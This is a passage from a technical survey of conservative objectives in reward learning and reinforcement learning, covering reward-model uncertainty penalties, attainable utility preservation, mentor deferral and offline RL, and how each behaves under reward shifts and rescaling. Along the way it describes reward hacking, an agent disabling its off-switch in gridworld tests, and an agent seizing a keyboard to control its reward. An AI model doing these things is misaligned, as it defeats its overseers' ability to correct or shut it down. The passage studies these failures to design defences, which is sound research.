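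Their example has two responses with features (1, 1) and (1, 0). Comparing them gives information about the second weight only. The first feature is the same for both, so its weight just adds a constant, about which the data reveal nothing. The paper remarks that subtracting v "will not change the induced policy", but this holds only without the penalty. Suppose that λ is 0.01, f is 1 and the first response's estimated reward is 0.5 higher:

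| Reference vector v | Penalty on the first response | Penalty on the second | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 10.05 | 10.00 | First |
| (1, 0), the second response | 1.00 | 0 | Second |
| (1, 1), the first response | 0 | 1.00 | First |

Without a reference, uncertainty about the reward's additive constant makes the penalties on both responses huge and almost equal, so the rule is hardly cautious about the difference between their rewards. Scoring against a reference makes the rule cautious, but it then favours whichever response is the reference.

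As a rule of thumb, Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as the reference v. Because the same v is used for every prompt, constants that differ by prompt cancel fully only if v is the average feature vector of reference responses to those same prompts. Doubling the fitted weights also requires doubling f.

Their main result concerns a problem with four possible actions. Picking the action with the highest fitted reward falls short of the best action by at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons the data contain. The pessimistic estimator's shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n comparisons. Simulations with 10 to 500 comparisons showed the same pattern. In general, the bound on its shortfall is proportional to ‖φ_π* − v‖, where π* is the best policy and v is the reference, so the bound is small only if the data cover the differences between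 the best responses and the reference.

### Comparing a whole policy with its references

Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, bring this idea to full-size language models. Their method, AdvPO, uses the inputs to the reward model's final layer as features and considers all final-layer weights within a confidence region. The worst case has a closed form, which simplifies to:

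V(π) = (average reward of π) − (average reward of the references) − b·‖g‖ − β·KL(π‖π_ref)

Here g is the policy's average feature vector minus that of the reference responses, and b sets the size of the region. Because g is based on an average, the differences of two responses from the references can cancel if they are opposite, leaving no penalty. Zhang and colleagues prove that penalizing the average difference is less pessimistic than penalizing each response separately.

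Any acceptable answers can serve as references, such as the starting model's own responses. The paper's experiments used the responses that annotators had preferred. Its argument for using references requires the references' true reward to be positive on average, but this condition has no fixed meaning, because adding a constant to the true reward can make the condition true or false without changing the objective.

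They trained 7-billion-parameter models on assistant dialogues and on summaries of Reddit posts. GPT-4 judged pairs of responses, and three people decided whenever it called a tie or changed its verdict after the responses swapped places. These are AdvPO's win and loss rates, with ties making up the rest:

| Opponent | Dialogues: wins, losses | Summaries: wins, losses |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 31.0%, 20.0% | 75%, 18% |
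| PPO with the references' reward subtracted | 35.5%, 25.0% | 55%, 39% |
| AdvPO without references | 36.5%, 30.5% | 74%, 17% |
| Same uncertainty, penalized per response | 36.0%, 24.5% | 67%, 30% |

References clearly helped on summaries, but perhaps not by making the method appropriately cautious. AdvPO beat ordinary PPO by 57 percentage points, but beat PPO with the references' reward subtracted by only 16. Without an uncertainty penalty, this subtraction can't change which policy is best, so any benefit must come from how training proceeds. This interpretation is tentative because only 100 summaries were judged.

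Rescaling the reward after the subtraction makes the result depend on the zero point again. Zhang and colleagues restore the reward's original scale using the ratio of its running means before and after the subtraction. If the original mean is 2, adding 10 to every score raises it to 12 but leaves the mean after subtraction unchanged. The scaling factor therefore increases sixfold, as does the strength of the reward relative to the KL penalty. A ratio of standard deviations would avoid this.

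### Diminishing returns above the reference

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, call a response good if people would prefer it to a reference response. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of this is σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x)), where r_ref(x) is the reference's score. They train on its logarithm:

u(x, y) = log σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x))

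If the reward is the log probability that a response is good, the best policy under a KL penalty is proportional to the starting model's probability of the response times the probability that it is good, with only the second factor raised to the power 1/β. When β is 1, this is the same as sampling from the starting model and keeping only good responses.

The function u is almost a straight line well below the reference and levels off above it. Suppose two responses beat the reference 99% and 99.9% of the time. At β = 1, training on the raw reward multiplies the odds of the second relative to the first by about 10, while training on u multiplies them by only 1.01. Training on u therefore does little to push the policy toward very high scores, which are often errors.

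For helpfulness, Wang and colleagues sampled 64 responses per prompt from the starting model and used the 85th percentile of their scores as the reference. For harmlessness, they used stock refusals such as "I can't answer that." Shifting all the scores for a prompt moves the reference by the same amount, so the shift cancels when the reference is subtracted.

Wang and colleagues trained a small PaLM 2 model on each reward separately. At every distance from the starting model, the transformed reward gave higher win rates than the raw one, according to two judges. It also reduced two behaviors that exploit the reward models, formatting answers as lists and advising users to consult a professional. In ablation tests, subtracting the reference score alone changed nothing. This fits the theory, but Zhang and colleagues' comparisons suggest a gain. Using the log-sigmoid alone, with a reference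 score of 0 for every prompt, made the results worse.

The unit still matters. For a single reward model, rescaling doesn't change how u ranks responses, but it does change how strongly training favours one over another. With several rewards, it can change the ranking too. Wang and colleagues add up the transformed rewards, which gives the log-probability that a response is good in every respect if the judgments are independent:

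| | A | B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leads over the reference | 1.5 and −0.5 | 0.2 and 0.2 | |
| Probability of being good on both | 30.9% | 30.2% | A |
| Same, after doubling all scores | 25.6% | 35.8% | B |

Inflated scores make this rule more cautious, because a large lead on one reward makes up for less of a shortfall on the other. The formula requires reward gaps in the log-odds units of the Bradley-Terry model. If a calibration test shows that a reward model's gaps are twice as large as they should be, an engineer can halve them before applying the sigmoid.

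The levelling-off would also limit the damage from a sign error. With a negated reward, the policy gets more reward for responses that lose to the reference, but once a response clearly loses, making it worse adds little.

### Assuming only a correlation with the true reward

These methods all rely to some extent on the size of a reward gap. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, assume only that the reward used in training, which they call a proxy, has a positive correlation ρ with the true reward over a base policy's behavior. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under the base policy.

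One conservative objective is the proxy reward minus s·√(1 − ρ²)·√χ², where s is the proxy's standard deviation under the base policy π_ref, ρ is its correlation with the true reward under that policy, and χ² measures how far the new policy π has moved from π_ref. For one prompt, χ² is Σ π(y)²/π_ref(y) − 1. Doubling the proxy doubles s, so the penalty doubles too.

One experiment used a language model, with a larger reward model standing in for the true reward. The base policy scored 16.37, and unrestrained training lowered this to 9.16. The best KL penalty gave 16.81 and the best χ² penalty 16.94. The penalty coefficients were chosen using the true reward, which a developer can't observe.

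In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) replace this penalty with an exact worst case. They standardize the proxy by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, both taken under the reference policy. They then consider every true reward with mean M, standard deviation S and correlation ρ with the proxy.

In standard units, any such reward is ρ times the proxy plus √(1 − ρ²) times something uncorrelated with it. The policy's change, π/π_ref − 1, divides in the same way. One part follows the proxy and has size m, the new policy's average standardized proxy reward. The other is uncorrelated with the proxy and has size √(χ² − m²). The adversary does most harm by pointing the uncorrelated part of the reward directly against the uncorrelated part of the change:

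Worst case = M + S·(ρm − √(1 − ρ²)·√(χ² − m²))

M and S affect every policy's value in the same way, so they don't change which policy is best. Standardizing removes the proxy's zero point and unit. The method is therefore invariant to positive affine transformations of the proxy and the true reward, even if the two are transformed differently.

For example, suppose the reference policy gives three responses equally often and a developer considers always giving the one with the highest proxy score:

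| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy score | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Standardized proxy | 1.22 | 0 | −1.22 |
| Worst true reward at ρ = 0.5 | 0 | 1.22 | −1.22 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the top-scoring response may be only average, so switching to it isn't guaranteed to be an improvement. At 0.9, the guaranteed improvement is 0.79 standard deviations. Laidlaw and colleagues' bound gives only 0.68, but algebra shows that the two formulas always give the same answer on whether a policy is sure to beat the reference.

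When rewards are normalized across all prompts together, constants that differ between prompts still inflate the standard deviation, which makes this method more conservative. Standardizing within each prompt would fix this. A negated proxy has a correlation of −ρ with the true reward, but the method still uses +ρ, so it favors the wrong responses.

This invariance requires someone to choose a value for ρ. Liu and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 0.9 and kept the one that gave the best worst-case result. This search doesn't measure the actual correlation, which they note could be estimated from true rewards for a sample of actions. The assumption also doesn't restrict rewards for actions the reference policy never takes, where the worst case can be arbitrarily bad.

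They report detailed results for simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and tomato watering. At the chosen values of ρ, the trained policies' worst cases were between 1.4 and 268 standard deviations below the reference policy's average reward. The reference policy scores 0 on this scale, so it was the better choice in all four simulations by the method's own criterion, and training had evidently not found the best worst-case policy. Yet the trained policies earned more true reward than the reference policy in all four, so a developer who insisted on a guarantee would have missed a real improvement.

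### Is a privileged default a fault?

On one view, caution means favouring a default. Laidlaw and colleagues call the base policy a natural threshold, because a designer whose optimized policy does worse may be better off with the base policy. People have often seen how the default behaves, which gives them evidence that isn't in the reward models. If the objective is the minimum score relative to the default across models, an optimizer leaves the default only for a response that every model scores higher. This is the unanimous ranking from utility theory, with the default used to settle cases where the models disagree. A cautious rule that is unaffected by adding a different constant to each model's rewards needs some outside point of comparison anyway, and a tested default is a reasonable one.

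The opposing view is that the default has zero uncertainty only because its own score is subtracted from it. The models may score the default very differently, and the subtraction moves that variation onto the alternatives. Suppose the default is 1 point better than the alternative under one model and 100 points worse under another. The alternative's leads are −1 and +100, while the default's is always 0, so choosing the highest minimum lead keeps the default and risks losing 100 points to avoid a possible loss of 1.

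A rule called minimax regret handles this case better. For each model, it measures how far a response falls short of that model's favourite, and it picks the response whose largest shortfall is smallest. The default's largest shortfall is 100 and the alternative's is 1, so it picks the alternative. Separate constants cancel, as they do with a reference, and no response has a special status. In the first example, with leads of +1 and −1, A and B tie. The price, as with z-scores, is that a third response can break this tie, here by becoming one model's favourite. (Liu and colleagues suggest using regret to deal with the unknown correlation, by minimizing the largest shortfall across values of ρ.)

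Which view is right seems to depend on what we know about the default from sources other than the reward models. If people have tested a starting model for months, there is some reason to give it the benefit of the doubt. A stock refusal is a good default when someone asks how to make a weapon, but a poor one when someone asks what to do about an overdose.

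## Attainable utility preservation and deferral to a mentor

For an agent that acts over many steps, the obvious default is to do nothing. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) builds a cautious objective around this default, called attainable utility preservation (AUP). It addresses the case where designers give an agent the wrong reward and correct it later. A factory robot with a faulty reward might break expensive equipment, and correcting the reward wouldn't repair the equipment. AUP therefore discourages actions that greatly change how well the robot could pursue other goals. The designers don't need to know the right goal in advance, because broken equipment hinders many goals at once.

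### The penalty and its divisor

The designer supplies a primary reward R for the agent to pursue, and a set of N auxiliary rewards. For each auxiliary reward Rᵢ, the Q-value Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward the agent could expect if it took action a in state s and then did as well as possible by Rᵢ. A reward t steps away counts for γᵗ of its size, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. The agent also has a no-op action, ∅, which means doing nothing for one step. AUP then replaces the primary reward with:

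R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

PENALTY(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

The no-op plays the same role as the reference response in the previous section. The penalty treats increases and decreases in a Q-value equally. If it penalized only decreases, an agent that expected its operators to shut it down could disable the off-switch without penalty, since staying on only increases its ability to pursue the auxiliary goals.

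Turner and colleagues include SCALE because they want the penalty to be "roughly invariant to the absolute magnitude of the auxiliary Q-values". Their reason comes straight from utility theory: a positive affine transformation of a reward doesn't change which policy is best for it, so the size of its Q-values is arbitrary. They suggest two divisors. One is the PENALTY of some mild action. The other, which they use in their experiments and which requires positive auxiliary rewards, is the agent's total ability to pursue the auxiliary goals after doing nothing:

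SCALE(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

### Transforming the auxiliary rewards

The paper's appendix proves that the first divisor, the PENALTY of a mild action, achieves this. Suppose every auxiliary reward r becomes cr + b at each step, with c greater than zero. The best policy for each reward stays the same, and the constant adds b + γb + γ²b + … to its value, so:

Qᵢ′(s, a) = cQᵢ(s, a) + b/(1 − γ)

The constant cancels in every difference between two Q-values, so PENALTY is multiplied by c. If SCALE is itself the PENALTY of a mild action, it is also multiplied by c, and the ratio doesn't change. AUP is then strictly invariant to transformations of the auxiliary rewards. The appendix doesn't cover the default SCALE, which is a sum of Q-values instead of a sum of differences. By the same formula, it becomes c·SCALE + Nb/(1 − γ). The factor c still cancels in the ratio, but b doesn't.

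Take a single auxiliary reward with a Q-value of 8 after some action, 10 after the no-op and 9.5 after a mild action. Suppose the first action also earns a primary reward of 0.1, the no-op earns nothing, and λ is 0.67:

| | PENALTY / default SCALE | AUP reward of the action | PENALTY / mild action's PENALTY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Q-values | 2/10 | −0.03 | 2/0.5 = 4 |
| After adding 10 | 2/20 | +0.03 | 2/0.5 = 4 |
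| After doubling | 4/20 | −0.03 | 4/1 = 4 |

With the default SCALE, the agent does nothing under the original values but takes the action after the shift. A small change in reward can produce such a shift. At the γ of 0.996 used in the experiments, adding 0.04 to the auxiliary reward at every step raises its Q-values by 10. Subtracting 7.5 from the Q-values makes the agent more cautious by raising the ratio from 0.2 to 0.8, but subtracting 15 makes SCALE negative, which turns the penalty into a bonus. Requiring positive auxiliary rewards rules out the bonus, but shifts can still make the agent more or less cautious.

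A mild-action divisor has its own weakness, because it is close to zero if the mild action chosen has almost no effect on the auxiliary goals. It also corrects for rescaling only when all the auxiliary rewards are scaled by the same factor. Doubling just one makes it count twice as much relative to the others. Shifts cancel even if they differ between auxiliary rewards, since AUP compares each reward only with itself.

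Negating an auxiliary reward changes its penalty, because the Q-value of −Rᵢ measures how low the agent could push Rᵢ. This would hardly matter in the experiments, because the researchers drew each auxiliary reward at random between 0 and 1, so the reversed reward 1 − Rᵢ was exactly as likely as Rᵢ.

### The gridworld experiments

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five small gridworlds, each with one tempting side effect. The agent could:

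- push a crate into a corner, where it would be stuck
- bump into a person pacing back and forth
- disable its off-switch
- rescue a vase from a conveyor belt and then put it back
- stop a pallet on its way to a person

The agent received a primary reward of 1 for reaching the goal (or, in the vase world, for saving the vase). Causing the side effect cost 2 points in the evaluation, but the agent never observed that cost. Each trial used 30 random auxiliary rewards, with λ at 0.67. The table shows which agents achieved the best outcome in each world:

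| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relative reachability | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| AUP, one-step comparison | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| AUP, planning nine steps ahead | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same, penalizing only decreases | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| The same, compared with never having acted | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

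Relative reachability is an earlier method that penalizes an agent for making states harder to reach. Its agent put the vase back because the penalty was based on a comparison with a world in which the agent had never acted. The vase breaks in that world, so the agent kept incurring a penalty while the vase was intact. The last version of AUP used the same comparison, and its agent also put the vase back.

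The one-step version failed on the off-switch because it could do nothing now and still disable the switch on the next step. Under an auxiliary reward of 1 point per step for staying on, disabling the switch immediately gains only 1 point over waiting a step, but 250 points over being shut down. The planning version detected the difference because it had a perfect model of the world and compared outcomes over several steps.

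Random goals work surprisingly well. In the crate world, five of them were enough, which suggests that trapping the crate interferes with most goals. But the worlds are tiny, and the experiments varied λ, γ and the number of auxiliary rewards without shifting the rewards themselves. Drawing the rewards from 1 to 2 instead of 0 to 1 would have roughly doubled the default SCALE and left most penalties unchanged, which is like halving λ. Small values of λ led to side effects in the crate world, so a large enough shift should too.

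### What λ measures

PENALTY divided by SCALE is a pure number, so λ is in points of primary reward. If the primary reward R becomes cR + b, the appendix shows that multiplying λ by c gives:

cR + b − cλ · PENALTY / SCALE = c·R_AUP + b

The best policy is then the same as before. For the primary reward, AUP therefore has only invariance after resetting parameters.

In the gridworlds, the effect of λ depends directly on SCALE, the unit in which the penalty is measured. Reaching the goal ends the episode, so the agent can no longer pursue any auxiliary goal and every auxiliary Q-value becomes 0. PENALTY then equals the default SCALE, so their ratio is 1 and the agent's AUP reward for reaching the goal is 1 − λ. Since doing nothing has no penalty, an agent with λ above 1 never ends the episode by reaching the goal, as Turner and colleagues observed.

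That threshold is 1 because the goal is worth 1. If the goal were worth 10, the agent would keep finishing until λ passed 10. If it were worth 0.5, the agent would not finish at the λ of 0.67 used in the experiments, since finishing would bring −0.17.

The appendix's invariance result also requires the constant added to the reward to apply after the episode ends. Suppose the auxiliary Q-value after a no-op is 10, the mild action's PENALTY is 0.5, and the constant raises the Q-values of all continuing actions by 10. An action that ends the episode still has a Q-value of 0, because no further steps receive the constant. With the mild-action divisor, the ratio for ending the episode rises from 10/0.5 = 20 to 20/0.5 = 40. With the default SCALE, the ratio stays at 1, since 10/10 becomes 20/20. Adding a constant to the primary reward can also change behavior, because an agent that gets an extra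 point for every step has a reason to put off reaching the goal and ending the episode.

If the primary reward has the wrong sign, the agent will avoid the goal, but the penalty doesn't depend on that sign, so it still discourages large side effects. This is an advantage over a penalty that measures only uncertainty about the primary reward, since reward models can give similar rewards and all have the wrong sign.

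Turner and colleagues suggest lowering λ until the agent starts to behave usefully, which is a practical way to find a new λ after the primary reward's unit changes. Starting too high is fairly safe, because the agent then does little or nothing. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) automate the adjustment in a method derived from AUP. Their method has no SCALE because it tunes λ while the system runs.

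### Dropping the divisor

The next version of AUP, presented in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020), also dropped SCALE, but its λ followed a preset schedule. The penalty was the average absolute change in the auxiliary Q-values, so shifts cancel completely, apart from the problem with episode endings. However, doubling the auxiliary rewards doubles the penalty, so λ now depends on the units of the auxiliary rewards as well as those of the primary reward.

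These experiments used SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states. The usual auxiliary reward was a single number from a neural network trained to compress images of the game, so its unit was an arbitrary result of training. Turner and colleagues note that this reward isn't comparable from one trial to the next. They tuned the settings on one task and reused them on three others. During training, λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1.

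On a task where new cells appeared at random, AUP earned 111% of the reward of ordinary PPO with 39% of its side effects. On another task, it removed only about a quarter of the side effects. The same schedule for λ therefore worked well enough to be useful despite the differences in reward scale between these runs. In a separate test, a final λ of 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and higher values made it stop moving altogether. Multiplying the auxiliary reward by ten would have the same effect as raising λ from 0.1 to 1.

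### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

Doing nothing is a poor default for an agent partway through a task that someone has to finish. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that can instead defer to a mentor, which may be a person or a policy that people already trust.

The agent considers many world-models. Each is a hypothesis about the observations and rewards that will follow from any sequence of actions, and the agent updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule. At every step it selects models from most to least probable until their total probability exceeds a threshold β, such as 95%. It then finds the policy with the highest expected reward under whichever of those models is worst for that policy. This is the maxmin rule from utility theory, applied to world-models. The policy's worst-case expected reward, Y, lies between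 0 and 1 because each reward does and the discount weights add up to 1.

Cohen's forum post, also titled *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, gives the example of an agent that is unsure whether its reward depends on how satisfied its operators are or on which keys someone presses on a particular computer. Seizing the keyboard may be the best plan under the second hypothesis, but it is terrible under the first. An agent that takes both hypotheses seriously assigns the plan the lower of the two values.

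To decide whether to defer, the agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs, and computes the value X of letting that mentor act in that world. It also draws a positive random number Z, for example uniformly between 0 and 2. It defers in two cases:

X > Y + Z, or Y = 0

In the first case, the agent asks for help because the mentor seems likely to do much better. Cohen and Hutter call the second case the zero condition.

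"Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism" proves that the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's, while the probability of deferring falls to zero. It also proves that if an event in a very broad class has never happened before, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the one to cause it, even if nobody knows how to define the event.

### Why the zero has to be the worst outcome

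The proof of the safety result depends on the zero point of the reward. For any event E that hasn't happened yet, the proof uses a twin of the true world-model that makes the same predictions until E happens and then predicts a reward of 0 forever. Until E happens, no evidence can distinguish the two, so the twin's probability stays a fixed fraction of the true model's. If β is close enough to 1, the twin is always among the models the agent considers.

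The twin assigns a value of 0, the lowest possible, to any policy that causes E immediately. If some other policy has a worst case above 0, the agent prefers it. If no policy does, Y is 0 and the mentor decides. Either way, the agent doesn't cause E. The probability that this ever fails is at most (1 − β)/p, where p is the twin's initial probability. If p is 0.01, β must be at least 0.9999 to keep this bound at or below 1%.

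The maxmin part of the agent is strictly invariant to a positive affine transformation of all rewards in all world-models. The zero condition isn't, because it compares Y with a fixed number. Suppose that every available policy might cause something unprecedented, so that each has the lowest possible worst case, and that X is 0.4:

| | Lowest possible reward | Y | X | Chance of deferring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
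| Original rewards | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 100% |
| After adding 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 20% |
| After adding 0.5, condition changed to Y = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 100% |
| After doubling | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 100% |

In the second row, Y is never 0, so the zero condition doesn't apply. That leaves the first condition, which holds when Z is below 0.4, or 20% of the time. The rest of the time the agent acts by itself. All its policies have the same worst case, so it breaks the tie arbitrarily and may well pick one that causes a catastrophe.

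Doubling the rewards leaves the zero condition intact, because twice 0 is still 0. The same is true of the confidence preferences in the section on utility theory, where the worst consequence is also assumed to have a utility of 0. But the first condition depends on the unit of reward. When Y is above 0, doubling the rewards increases a gap of 0.4 between X and Y to 0.8, which raises the chance of deferring from 20% to 40% unless Z doubles too.

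The agent can therefore be made invariant if someone multiplies Z by the new scale and moves the zero condition to the new lowest reward. Here the designer knows the lowest reward because they chose the range.

The range fixes the zero, so the rewards the agent receives can shift within that range. If the operators raise every reward by 0.2 without exceeding 1, the agent still considers the twin that predicts 0 forever, and the safety result still holds. If they give rewards that are too low, the agent may stop being useful. Cohen and Hutter assume that real rewards always stay above some small positive number, so that the zero condition applies only finitely often. Cohen points out in a forum post that breaking this assumption would invalidate only the performance results, not the safety results.

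Reversing the rewards within their range, from r to 1 − r, also leaves the safety result intact, since the proof doesn't depend on what the reward measures. The agent would still avoid unprecedented events, but it would aim for bad outcomes that have a precedent. Plain negation, from r to −r, is worse because rewards would then lie between −1 and 0, and the zero condition would apply only when even the worst case had the highest possible value.

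Cohen acknowledges that no computer could run this agent with a realistic set of world-models. A practical version would have to estimate Y, and an estimate is almost never exactly 0. The designer would have to replace the condition Y = 0 with Y < δ for some small number δ, which would depend on the reward's unit as well as its zero point.

A larger problem is that a reward model fitted to comparisons has no lowest possible score. A designer could set a minimum by raising every score below −10 to −10 and treating −10 as the worst outcome. But each prompt's scores include an arbitrary constant. If the constant for one prompt is −40, all the ordinary responses to it may be raised to −10, and the agent will then defer every time.

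Another option is to use the probability that people would prefer a response to a reference response. This probability always lies between 0 and 1, and the prompt's constant cancels. But a probability near 0 means only that people would almost never choose the response over the reference. A clumsy answer and a catastrophic one can both score close to 0, so the agent could defer to its mentor even when the only problem is bad writing.

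## Offline reinforcement learning with shifted or negated rewards

An agent trained by offline reinforcement learning can't try anything out during training, and it has no mentor to hand control to when it meets something new, as Cohen and Hutter's agent does. It learns from a fixed dataset of transitions, each recording a state, the action taken, the reward and the next state. This suits areas such as robotics and medicine, where trial and error is expensive or dangerous.

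The data contain direct evidence only about the recorded actions. For any other action, a neural network has to extrapolate the Q-value, and a policy that maximizes Q-values will favor actions the network overrates. An online agent would try those actions, receive less reward than predicted and correct the estimate, but an offline agent can't. *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Fujimoto and Gu, 2021) treats this extrapolation error as the key problem of the field. Offline methods are therefore pessimistic. They lower the value of whatever the data don't cover, or keep the policy close to the recorded actions.

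### When a constant pays for survival

Adding b to the reward at every step adds b(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ) to the return of an episode that lasts T steps. If every episode has the same length, every policy's return changes by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. If episodes can end early, a positive b favors longer episodes and a negative b favors shorter ones. This happens because the steps after an episode ends implicitly have a reward of 0, and the shift isn't applied to them. The ice-cream example in the section on utility theory makes the same mistake.

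Take a task that gives a reward of 1 for reaching a goal, which ends the episode, and 0 for every other step. Reaching the goal on step T is worth γᵀ⁻¹. After adding b to every reward, it is worth:

γᵀ⁻¹ · (1 − bγ/(1 − γ)) + b/(1 − γ)

With γ at 0.99 and no time limit, the returns are:

| | Goal on step 10 | Goal on step 100 | Never reaching it | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rewards | 0.91 | 0.37 | 0 | Step 10 |
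| After adding 0.02 | 1.10 | 1.64 | 2 | Never |
| After subtracting 1 | −8.6 | −63.0 | −100 | Step 10 |

The bracketed term in the formula turns negative once b exceeds (1 − γ)/γ, or about 0.0101, so a bonus of 2% of the goal's value is enough to make the agent avoid the goal.

The last row corresponds to a common practice on AntMaze, a set of benchmark tasks in which a simulated four-legged robot walks through a maze. Developers subtract 1 from every reward, so the robot receives −1 at each step until it reaches the goal. If reaching the goal ends the episode, the new return is exactly 100 times the old one minus 100. The best policy stays the same, even in a random environment. But the subtraction, which looks like a simple shift, also multiplies every difference between returns by 100, which matters for any method whose caution depends on the scale of returns.

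In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) made a similar change to Meta-World, a set of robot-arm tasks. They changed the reward range from [0, 10] to [−1, 0] and ended each episode at success. With the original rewards, ending the episode at success could have made hovering just short of the goal more rewarding than reaching it.

A negative shift can change which policy is best when failure ends the episode. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the reward is 1 for each step without a fall, plus forward speed, minus a small penalty for effort. Suppose a good policy receives 2 per step. Subtracting 3 from every reward gives hopping forever a return of −100, while falling on the first step gives a return only a few points below zero, so the best policy is to fall immediately.

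### Four standard methods

The table shows how four methods respond when all episodes have the same length, so that rewards for surviving longer play no part. In the first row, u measures uncertainty. A developer chooses the coefficients λ, X and α.

| Method | Conservative part | After a shift | After a rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOPO | Subtracts λu from the reward | Same choice | Same choice only if λ rescales too |
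| MOReL | Gives −X per step after entering an unknown state | Same choice only if −X shifts too | Same choice only if X and a threshold rescale too |
| Conservative Q-learning | Lowers the Q-values of rare actions, with strength α | Same choice | Same choice only if α rescales too |
| TD3+BC | Charges for distance from the recorded action | More or less imitation | Same choice |

*MOPO* (Yu, Thomas et al., 2020) trains an ensemble of models to predict the next state and reward, then trains a policy on experience simulated by those models. It replaces the reward r with r − λu, where the uncertainty u is the largest standard deviation that any model in the ensemble predicts. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, still gives r − λu as the generic formula, and *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) applies the penalty to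 real robots.

λ should, in theory, be large enough to offset the harm a wrong prediction could do. If rewards are at most r_max in absolute value, no policy's value exceeds r_max/(1 − γ), and the theory sets λ to γ·r_max/(1 − γ). For rewards between −1 and 1 and a γ of 0.99, λ is 99. This λ scales with the reward, but it also changes when the reward is shifted. Adding 10 to every reward raises r_max to 11 and λ to 1,089, although adding a constant can't make a wrong prediction more harmful. Using half the range of the rewards instead of r_max would keep shifts from affecting λ.

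In practice, u is only a rough estimate of the models' error, so Yu and colleagues choose λ by hand. Doubling λ when the rewards double is only approximately right, because u combines the spread of the predicted reward with that of the predicted state. MOPO builds on MBPO, which has no penalty, and had a higher average score than MBPO in 11 of 12 benchmark settings. The exception was a Hopper dataset that included expert behavior, where MOPO scored 23.7, MBPO 56.0 and plain imitation 111.9. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) also reports that MOPO often can't match an expert whose behavior is in its data.

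MOReL also learns a model, but it divides states and actions into known and unknown ones. In the version that Li and colleagues analyze, taking an unknown action moves the agent to a state where it receives a reward of −X at every step forever. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, X is 1 and γ is 0.99. Entering the unknown is then worth about −100, and staying in known territory is worth between 0 and 100. If 2 is subtracted from the recorded rewards, staying is worth between −200 and −100. Entering the unknown is now at least as good as staying, so the penalty encourages the agent to enter it. Setting −X below the lowest recorded reward by a fixed multiple of the reward range would prevent this. The threshold for calling something unknown would also have to scale with the rewards, because in this version it depends partly on how much the models' reward predictions differ.

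Conservative Q-learning, or CQL, needs no model of the environment. It adds a term to the usual squared-error loss that pushes down the Q-values of actions drawn from some fixed distribution and pushes up those of recorded actions. Its simplest form adds:

α · (average Q of drawn actions − average Q of recorded actions)

A constant cancels in the difference. But rescaling Q by a multiplies this term by a and the squared error by a², so α has to be multiplied by a as well. Consider a one-step task where the data contain action A 90% of the time, with a reward of 1, and action B 10% of the time, with a reward of 3. If the method draws both actions equally often and halves the squared error, the best fit is Q = r − α(0.5/p − 1), where p is the action's share of the data. With α at 0.5:

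| | Q of A | Q of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rewards | 1.22 | 1.00 | A |
| After adding 10 | 11.22 | 11.00 | A |
| After doubling | 2.22 | 4.00 | B |
| After doubling, α doubled too | 2.44 | 2.00 | A |

Developers usually run a version that replaces the first average with a log-sum-exp, a smooth approximation of the maximum. Larger Q-values bring the log-sum-exp closer to the true maximum, so resetting α alone after the reward is rescaled no longer restores the old behavior exactly. The choice of α can also differ between datasets that share a reward function. For HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, Li and colleagues selected an α of 0.1 on one dataset and 100 on another.

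Fujimoto and Gu's own method, TD3+BC, handles the unit directly. It adds imitation (BC stands for behavior cloning) to TD3, a standard algorithm, by choosing the policy π that maximizes the average of:

α · Q(s, π(s)) / (mean absolute Q) − (π(s) − a)²

"A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning" trains a policy to maximize Q while imitating the recorded actions. Q depends on the reward's scale but the imitation term does not, so the paper divides Q by its average absolute value over a batch of data and sets the weight on Q, α, to 2.5. Multiplying every reward by 10 multiplies both Q and the divisor by 10, so the policy stays the same.

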